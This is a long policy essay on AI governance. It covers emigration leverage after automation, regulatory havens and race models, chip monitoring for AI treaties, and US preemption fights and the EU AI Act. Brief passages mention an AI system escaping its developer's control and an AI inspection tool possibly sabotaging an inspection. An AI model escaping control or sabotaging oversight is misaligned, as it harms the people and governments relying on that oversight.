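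Other governments have also controlled who leaves. During the Mariel boatlift of 1980, Cuba sent the United States prisoners and people with chronic illnesses along with dissidents. Syria has required engineers to work for the state for five years before leaving, and Eritrea and Singapore restrict departure before national service. In *Restraining the Huddled Masses*, Miller and Peters (2020) add that emigration can also benefit an autocrat by bringing in trade and money from abroad and leaving a more loyal population behind.

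A government that needs its residents does not always treat them better. When East Germany was losing people it needed, it locked them in. After automation, a government would have less reason to do that, so most people might become freer to leave just as their leaving stopped mattering to the government. Letting opponents leave can also weaken the opposition. Michel and colleagues cite research showing that places in East Germany that lost more emigrants during the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989, even though the mass flight of that year helped bring down the regime.

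### What mobility has done to services and taxes

About 1.3 million Swedes, a quarter of the population, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mostly to the United States. *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz, 2018) examines how this affected the places they left. Severe frosts in the 1860s ruined harvests and drove people abroad, especially from districts near a major port. The paper compares districts with different combinations of frost and distance to a port to try to separate the effect of emigration from that of poverty or location.

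Districts that lost more people to emigration went on to have larger labour unions, higher turnout and more welfare spending per person. The spending was higher even before 1919, while wealthier citizens still had more votes. Karadja and Prawitz think workers who could easily join relatives in America had more bargaining power at home. They also cite Robert Margo's finding that Black Americans' ability to leave the South pushed politicians there to improve Black schools.

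The Swedish result may not hold up. The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom found that it depends on the choice of control variables, the statistical method and the measure of emigration, according to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022). Even if the result is right, it comes from a time when Swedish employers needed the workers who threatened to leave and America let nearly all of them in. Neither condition would hold for most people after full automation.

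Taxes show more clearly whom governments try to keep. Denmark's temporary tax break went only to highly paid foreigners. The world's average headline tax rate on company profits has fallen from about 40 percent in 1980 to under 25 percent, and competition for investment is one of the main reasons.

### Whether capital can do the job instead

Capital and computing power could still leave. A data centre can't move, but its chips go out of date within a few years, and the owner can put the next ones in another country. A government that seized property or ran dishonest courts would lose that investment.

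This would push governments to serve whoever owned the chips. Residents would also benefit from honest courts, but the owners would want low taxes and wouldn't need good schools. Foreign ownership puts more strain on the public budget. In the model of Bastani and colleagues, profits paid abroad escape the tax on spending, and also the tax on capital if that is due where the owner lives. If foreigners supply all the new capital, automation strains the budget even when the government freezes public services.

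Citizens could instead own some of the capital. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an essay in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed taxing capital and using the money to give citizens ownership. Suppose a resident owns shares that pay $40,000 a year. At the European rates, that person pays about $7,800 in tax on the dividends and $5,300 in tax on spending, and uses $10,000 of services, so V is about +$3,100. The government has already given the shares away, so it saves nothing on them when the owner leaves.

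The result depends on where the tax falls. If the government taxes profits where the machines are located, it still collects the $7,800 after the owner leaves, and V is about −$4,700. Share ownership therefore restores the threat to leave only if the dividends are large enough and the tax on them follows the owner. Owning shares would also help people gain admission elsewhere, since other countries already compete for people with private incomes. But the government must be unable to take the shares back once it no longer needs the owners' consent.

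### Rights that people can take with them

A public income could also follow people abroad. Suppose the recipient in the table keeps the $20,000 after moving, and the old country pays the new one $10,000 for services. The new country gains $3,300 in tax on the person's spending, so it has a reason to let them in. The old country pays $30,000 whether or not the person stays, but loses the $3,300 in tax if they leave, so V becomes slightly positive and both conditions hold again.

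In the European Union, many pensioners can take a state pension to another member country, and the country paying it covers their health care. This works because European law binds both governments. A government with no court above it would be tempted to stop paying people who had left and could no longer vote or protest. Portable rights like these therefore suit a federation, or small states under a strong treaty, much better than fully independent states.

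### Voice without exit

Democracies already look after many people with a negative V. Retired people typically receive far more from the government than they pay in tax, yet politicians seldom dare to cut pensions, because pensioners vote. East Germany's government, which did not depend on votes, welcomed the departure of its pensioners. Pensioners have unusual advantages, since many feel they have earned their pensions and younger voters expect to grow old, but their treatment in democracies is still good evidence that elections can protect people whose departure would save the state money.

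AI might make voice (pressing a government to change instead of leaving) more effective. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models read people's private opinions and drafted statements for the group to endorse. People preferred these to statements written by humans, and the process helped them converge. That could help a large population agree on what to demand, but it wouldn't make a government meet those demands.

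A vote can remove a leader because officials, police and soldiers will stop obeying one who has lost. If machines do those jobs, somebody has to make sure the machines would stop obeying too, which is a reason to settle the rules early. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to serve citizens, and the same reasoning applies to control over automated police and armies. Norway's history with oil also suggests that good institutions work best when they are in place before the money arrives.

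### Surveillance and the border

AI could make it much easier to stop people leaving. About two-thirds of autocracies already use exit visas, travel blacklists or control over passports, according to Michel and colleagues. East Germany needed an enormous staff to judge applications to leave, and its secret police kept 125 miles of files. An AI system could read everyone's messages and bank records and flag people preparing to go, even before they applied. It could also follow them abroad. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, counted 735 cases of governments pursuing people beyond their borders between 2014 and 2021.

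The people most at risk of being kept from leaving are those a government still needs, such as AI engineers, and those who know its secrets. Their departure would also hurt the government most, so surveillance would weaken the threat of exit where it still imposed some restraint. Opponents might be unable to leave as well. East Germany released many of its opponents because watching or jailing them was expensive and troublesome, but cheap automated monitoring would make it easier to keep such people at home and silent. Everyone else would probably find it harder to enter another country than to leave their own.

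### Evidence to look for

Local governments could provide an early test. In places such as Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres already pay a large share of local taxes. Researchers could compare such counties with similar ones, before and after the data centres arrived, to see whether spending on schools and health fell as residents' own taxes mattered less. If spending held steady or rose, that would suggest that votes were enough to sustain it, at least while state and national law protected the right to vote.

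Immigration rules would show whether the second condition was failing. If countries where AI had replaced many workers stopped admitting people for their skills but still admitted those with capital, that would support Drago and Laine's footnote.

Autocracies that automated their police and armies would be the most informative cases. Eibl and Hertog's findings imply that such governments would spend less on welfare once they stopped fearing revolt, although welfare programmes are often hard to reverse. If spending on people with no economic value to the state then stayed high for a decade or more, the argument from dependence would be much weaker than Kulveit and colleagues believe.

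## Whether many jurisdictions can keep dangerous AI out of regulatory havens

If one country forbids a dangerous training run, an AI company may be able to carry it out in another, and the people it endangers could live anywhere. If a technology is dangerous enough, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful jurisdiction that can use it. Much of the support for this objection to small jurisdictions comes from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

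### The least careful jurisdiction

Suppose that n jurisdictions each have a probability p of permitting a disaster in any one year, and that their risks are independent. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1 percent, that is about 10 percent a year for 10 jurisdictions and 87 percent for 200.

The result is very different if the risks have a common cause. Suppose a war scare happens one year in ten, each jurisdiction then has a 10 percent chance of permitting a disaster, and other years are safe. Each jurisdiction's average risk is still 1 percent a year, but the total can never exceed 10 percent:

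| Jurisdictions with the means | Independent risks | Risks from a common war scare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 200 | 87% | 10% |

Only jurisdictions with the means to cause a disaster add to the risk. If 5 of the world's 200 states have enough chips, the yearly risk is about 5 percent, however careless the other 195 are.

States also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 199 states each have a risk of 0.01 percent and one reckless state has a risk of 10 percent. The total risk is about 12 percent, and even if the careful states eliminated their own risk, it would still be 10 percent. The formula also does not account for developers moving to the reckless state in search of lax rules, as they would.

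A world government would have some risk. With a 1 percent risk each year, it would be far safer than 200 independent states that each had the same risk, but with a 10 percent risk it would be no safer than ten states at 1 percent each.

### Racing and the number of competitors

Competition could also make everyone less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

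In a model of n teams competing to build AI, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures enmity. At an e of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 for full safety, where μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. Below that cap, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity and falls as μ rises.

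With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Adding teams sometimes lowers the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. If μ is 4 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

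In this model, n is the number of competitors rather than jurisdictions, so three companies racing in one country count as three, and countries without chips don't count. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models such a race within one country. It assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three companies race. The chance falls to 53 percent with two companies and rises to 81 percent with four. If all three companies accept a common limit on the share of computing power they devote to improving their models, the chance falls to 6 percent, while restraint by one company reduces it much less. So a world government that let its companies race could be more dangerous than two states that agreed on a limit.

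Competitors may also slow down without any authority over them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing companies, with safety research advancing at a fixed speed. Once the leader's AI gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the hazard is high enough, the leader stops purely out of self-interest and waits for safety research to catch up. If it is low, both companies race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

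The two models seem to give opposite results on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This is probably because the teams in the first model choose their safety level once, while the companies in the second can watch each other and respond. If so, openness helps most when rivals have time to react to what they learn.

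### Havens for profits, ships and medical trials

Companies can use a tax haven without moving their factories. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), estimate that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to havens. Foreign-owned companies report slightly less profit per dollar of wages than local ones in most countries, but many times more in havens, which suggests they earned much of their haven profit elsewhere.

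Over 135 jurisdictions agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinationals. If a company reports $100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent, another government can collect the missing $10 million. The haven then gains nothing from its low rate and might as well collect the money itself. The tax works without the haven's consent, but it needs the support of the largest economies. After the United States threatened retaliation, governments agreed in January 2026 to exempt American multinationals from much of the system.

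Shipping has had regulatory havens for a century. American owners began registering ships in Panama in the 1920s, partly to avoid Prohibition and American labour rules. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register over 40 percent of the world's tonnage. Such "flags of convenience" once had terrible safety records. Since 1982, European countries have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports, where they can detain unsafe ones. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now do well in these inspections. But a "shadow fleet" of old tankers carrying Russian and Iranian oil, often under lax or false flags, avoids strict ports.

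Medical researchers have used havens too. In 2016 the American scientist William Halford tested a herpes vaccine on 20 people, mostly Americans, on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Kaiser Health News found that neither American regulators nor an ethics board had overseen the trial, and the island's government said nobody had told it about the trial. Companies have since offered experimental gene therapies in Próspera. American regulators can still refuse to approve a drug if its foreign trials lacked proper ethical review, but this protects future patients better than it protects the volunteers in those trials.

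### When strict standards spread

Strict rules can also spread from one jurisdiction to others. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state whose strict car-emission rules other states copied. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies often follow European rules on chemicals or privacy everywhere because they can't give up the European market and making separate products would cost more.

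The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Nearly every country joined. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. The treaty worked without a world government, but it helped that scientists could detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere.

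In all of these cases, strict jurisdictions have power over people who need their markets, ports or approval. That power should work well on a company that wants to sell an AI product in Europe, but it works much less well on a government that wants AI for its own army, or a criminal group that never intends to sell it. And if an AI system escapes its developer's control, it can harm countries that never allowed the product in.

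### Renting chips across borders

Data centres already move in response to rules, though mostly rules about land and electricity. When Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. A data centre's chips can also serve people in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train an AI model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

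American law allowed this kind of rental. Officials had taken the view since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. On 19 November 2026, BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, narrowed this gap with a new rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around its limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

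Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting work between sites. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

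This is strong evidence that a state controlling an essential input can enforce rules inside other jurisdictions. A place like Próspera could waive every safety law and still need chips from abroad. But the rule depends on who the customer is rather than whether the work is safe, so a reckless developer from a country without these restrictions could still rent the chips, while a careful Chinese one might not get a licence. Enforcement also depends on exporters knowing who the real customer is, and shell companies can hide this. American policy isn't uniformly strict. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse direct sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips.

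### Falling costs and new havens

The leading models are becoming more expensive to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that current training runs cost about $500 million in computing and expects the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Yet better algorithms quickly make any given level of ability cheaper to reach. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

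If training costs fell threefold a year, a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost $5 million in just over four years. If they fell sixtyfold a year, the same drop would take about 14 months. If the number of jurisdictions able to train such a model rose from 2 to 20, the yearly risk in the first calculation would rise from 2 to 18 percent.

Whether a regulatory haven matters depends on the kind of danger its AI models pose. A model that can help someone make a pandemic virus remains dangerous after better models appear, unless those models also provide a defence. If the danger comes from overpowering everyone else, a cheap copy of an old model is much less worrying. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if the gap between leading and cheaper models shrinks, many more actors may have to comply for regulation to work.

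A haven may be able to run a dangerous model that was trained elsewhere. Barnett notes that a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Open-weight models are already within months of the best closed ones, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett therefore thinks it is much easier to prevent dangerous training than to control a dangerous model afterwards.

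### What inspectors could detect

Those who think treaties could replace a world government propose controlling AI chips. Barnett describes a plan in which governments would ban training above a set amount of computation, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the limits easier to evade.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals. They think inspectors could control the chips they know about and track new ones, since three companies make nearly all the advanced memory and only one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Finding hidden chips is the weak point. Public sources link 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, but that about a million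 would remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, because it uses around 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 the whole data centre fits in a shipping container. These limits come from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government tries to hide a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

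One of the eight proposals would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which is far too few for satellites to detect. Clusters at the American rule's threshold of about 760 are also too small for satellites to detect, so officials must rely on sales records and informants.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check large-scale chip use: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews and spying. They think each could eventually provide substantial evidence on its own, but the technical methods still need a lot of research before they can withstand a determined cheat. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests the simpler test of demanding, at short notice, that a buyer send back some of its chips.

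| Method | Can detect | Cannot reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, or what the chips are doing |
| Electricity records | Large, steady use of power | Whether the power is for AI |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Visits by inspectors | What is at a known site that day | What happens between visits |
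| Devices attached to chips, once developed | Work that doesn't match what the owner declared | Work on undeclared chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams |

Research is even harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher thinks groups of chips that small are effectively undetectable. But researchers often need larger experiments to show that an idea works at scale, and those are easier to find. Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort spent on it to 1 to 10 percent of its former level.

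The remaining research could still make the treaty obsolete. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will drop below the satellites' limit of 10,000 in about two years, or in about seven months if it falls sixtyfold a year.

### Time to respond

Finding a violation helps only if other countries can respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two powers that agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But both countries keep acquiring chips, so if it resumed two years into the pause, it would need less than six. The leader must therefore detect cheating faster as the pause goes on, which means paying for more monitoring.

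With Gan's illustrative figures, monitoring becomes too expensive to justify after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. One scenario Gan examines calls for a five-year pause, which is longer than either period. The response time shortens as the stock of chips grows, so a treaty that also capped chip production could last much longer. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such a cap.

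### AI as a negotiator and inspector

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI deal-making tools before they are urgently needed. Suppose one government expects to gain 20 from a joint pause and another expects to lose 5. If the first also shares medical technology, losing 10 by doing so while the second gains 10, the first still gains 10 overall and the second gains 5. Diplomats can find such a deal between two countries, but with twenty countries and hundreds of possible concessions, AI could search far more combinations than they could.

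AI can't tell from an offer whether a government is honest about what it wants. The second government has a reason to claim it would lose 15. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation secret, no voluntary procedure can generally guarantee every worthwhile deal without outside money. A cleverer negotiator wouldn't remove this problem, but reliable evidence would reduce it.

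AI might be more useful for inspections, which governments often refuse for fear of revealing military secrets to rivals. Scher describes an AI system that would read a laboratory's code and report only possible violations. It could catch forbidden work in the files it received, but not in files the laboratory withheld. Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system and that the system wasn't sabotaging the inspection.

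### Denying chips and trade to defectors

A coalition could refuse to sell chips to countries that broke the rules or never joined. Three of the eight proposals include export controls on AI chips, but only one would also stop outsiders from renting computing power, the loophole that the American rule tries to narrow. Refusing to sell chips punishes cheating that others have found and makes it harder for outsiders to build up computing power, but it doesn't reveal cheating.

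This punishment takes effect slowly because a country's existing chips keep working, and in Gan's example the country could catch up within months. Export bans therefore work better against a small state hoping to become a haven than against China. Broader trade sanctions could hurt a great power more, but they would also hurt the countries imposing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very strong security for its models. Preventing foreign havens this way would depend on that one country being careful.

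Treaties look like a workable substitute for a world government as long as dangerous training needs tens of thousands of chips and only a few companies supply them. If a hundred chips become enough, a world government would have trouble too, because its satellites couldn't detect what is inside a shipping container any better than national ones can. Its advantage would be the right to search anywhere without asking permission. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors visit any site in a member country at short notice, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no government has ever used this provision.

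## Which level of government now regulates AI

No treaty gives inspectors a right to enter AI data centres, and the rules developers have to follow come from cities, states, national governments and the European Union. In the United States, federal, state and city governments are fighting over who may write these rules. Lawyers use the term preemption for a higher government's law overriding a lower one's. Congress can preempt state laws on almost anything that affects trade between states, but it has not yet passed a general law preempting state AI laws.

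### Orders and lawsuits

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In the memo creating the task force, the Justice Department said it planned to argue, among other things, that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

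The order did not cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no power to do that (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Federal officials could only sue, withhold money or pressure allies. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the White House pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to override state laws.

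Colorado gave way first. In 2024 it had passed a law to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026 (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the company's request to suspend it was pending (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on telling people when AI is involved. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit probably hastened a retreat that had already begun, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it and the legislature had already delayed it.

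Trump's attempt to block state AI regulations did not deter most states. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some sponsored by Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the technology industry's request for a veto.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws would still have applied to developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, by Trahan's account,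 the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data. It would also "federalize" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois apply to frontier models, the most capable ones.

On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had by then repealed the law the proposal singled out, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

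On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. It keeps the part on frontier models and leaves out the chapters on jobs, research and education. The two summaries from Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), show how much else changed:

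| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State laws preempted | Any that specifically target the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports |
| Length of the bar | Three years | No expiry date given |
| Regulator | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary of commerce |
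| Emergency power to halt a model | None | Yes, by the secretary of commerce |

The second bill's preemption is narrower but apparently permanent. Its declared targets are the three states' frontier-safety laws. California's law on training data would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, had asked for roughly this combination of narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

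The emergency power resembles the one that federalists want, except that the states would have no part in renewing a suspension. The secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, then for 90 days on a full finding. To renew a suspension, the secretary would have to make a new finding. Federal courts could review each order, and Congress would receive a copy. State attorneys general could still ask courts to impose the bill's ordinary fines, which run up to $1 million per violation per day.

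Over the summer, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, arguing that it restricts speech. The ban carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. In September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not decide whether the ban is constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

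In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

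### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. A federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal one. Since 1978, for instance, federal law has prevented states from regulating airline fares.

The June draft would have given developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents. If Congress passed that rule, its effect would depend on what each state already required:

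| State's own deadline | Deadline under a federal floor | Deadline under a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 days | 15 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| None | 15 days | 15 days |

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the minimum standards states had set into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's state.

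On 19 November, Trahan released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Also on 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which one of them, Sara Jacobs, called "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By early December, Congress had three serious frontier bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

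A federal floor could be hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal one in one respect and weaker in another. For example, a state might demand reports within three days, but only for incidents in which somebody died. A court or an agency would have to decide whether that law counted as more protective.

Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which makes a ceiling less likely to pass there. A floor would still have to pass the Senate, then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Unfinished bills also lapse when the new Congress begins. The House was already moving slowly. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

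Meanwhile, the White House has taken control of much frontier AI regulation without a statute. In June, Trump ordered voluntary reviews of new frontier models. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing a system where developers in effect need approval before release, and a White House task force had given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Law360 reports in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* that a watchdog group has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime". A statute could therefore limit federal power as well as extend it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let federal officials restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure.

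### What a patchwork costs

Supporters of a single national rule say fifty sets of laws would slow American companies in a race with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is mostly a forecast of economic growth based on the group's own assumptions, and it doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance. The group also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

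The Justice Department's memo repeats the executive order's claim that a patchwork of state laws is especially hard on start-ups. This is plausible for laws on hiring software or chatbots, which small companies also sell. It is much less plausible for frontier-safety laws, whose main duties fall on companies with very large revenues or training budgets. Yet the FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt the frontier-safety laws and leave states free to regulate the use of AI, so it would do little for the companies that the patchwork probably hurts most.

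A better argument for a ceiling is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California required changes to the model itself, the developer might make them everywhere, as companies often do with European rules, and Texans would be subject to a policy they had no vote on. The argument is weaker for reports and audits, because a company can send New York a report within three days without changing what it sells in Texas.

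Defenders of state laws often quote Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory by trying an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. States sometimes learn from one another. Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) found that states were more likely to copy children's health insurance programmes from those that had succeeded in insuring more poor children.

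Lawmakers already copy AI rules from one another. Illinois took elements of California's and New York's frontier AI laws and added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own safety policies. The June draft in Congress, released soon afterwards, also required outside audits, though its drafters may not have taken the idea from Illinois. State legislators have also moved away from broad anti-discrimination laws like Colorado's towards narrower ones.

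So far, though, states have copied one another's laws more than they have learned from the results. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, so nobody found out whether it reduced discrimination or drove employers away. It is too early to tell whether the frontier laws prevent accidents, and accidents on the scale they target are rare. The argument for states as laboratories is stronger for hiring software, where researchers could compare thousands of decisions across states within a year or two.

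### Europe's division of powers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for the whole Union but divides enforcement. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, test a model and have it withdrawn from the European market, and the Commission can fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can ask the Commission to act on a model but cannot enforce these rules themselves.

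National authorities supervise most AI products, including hiring software. If the Spanish authority finds that a program sold in several countries breaks the rules, it can order the supplier to correct or withdraw it. The authority then has to notify the Commission and the other members. If nobody objects within three months, the other members all have to restrict the program too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides. One country can therefore start a Europe-wide ban, but it can't keep a product off its own market once the Commission finds that the product complies.

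For most of these products, members cannot add their own requirements on matters the Act covers. They have more freedom on policing. The Act bans police from identifying faces in public in real time, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack. A member that wants to use these exceptions has to pass its own law, which can be stricter than the Act. Members can also give workers more protection from AI used by their employers.

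The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It also banned "nudification" apps from December 2026. In the United States, one state passed a similar ban, and the federal government opposed it in court.

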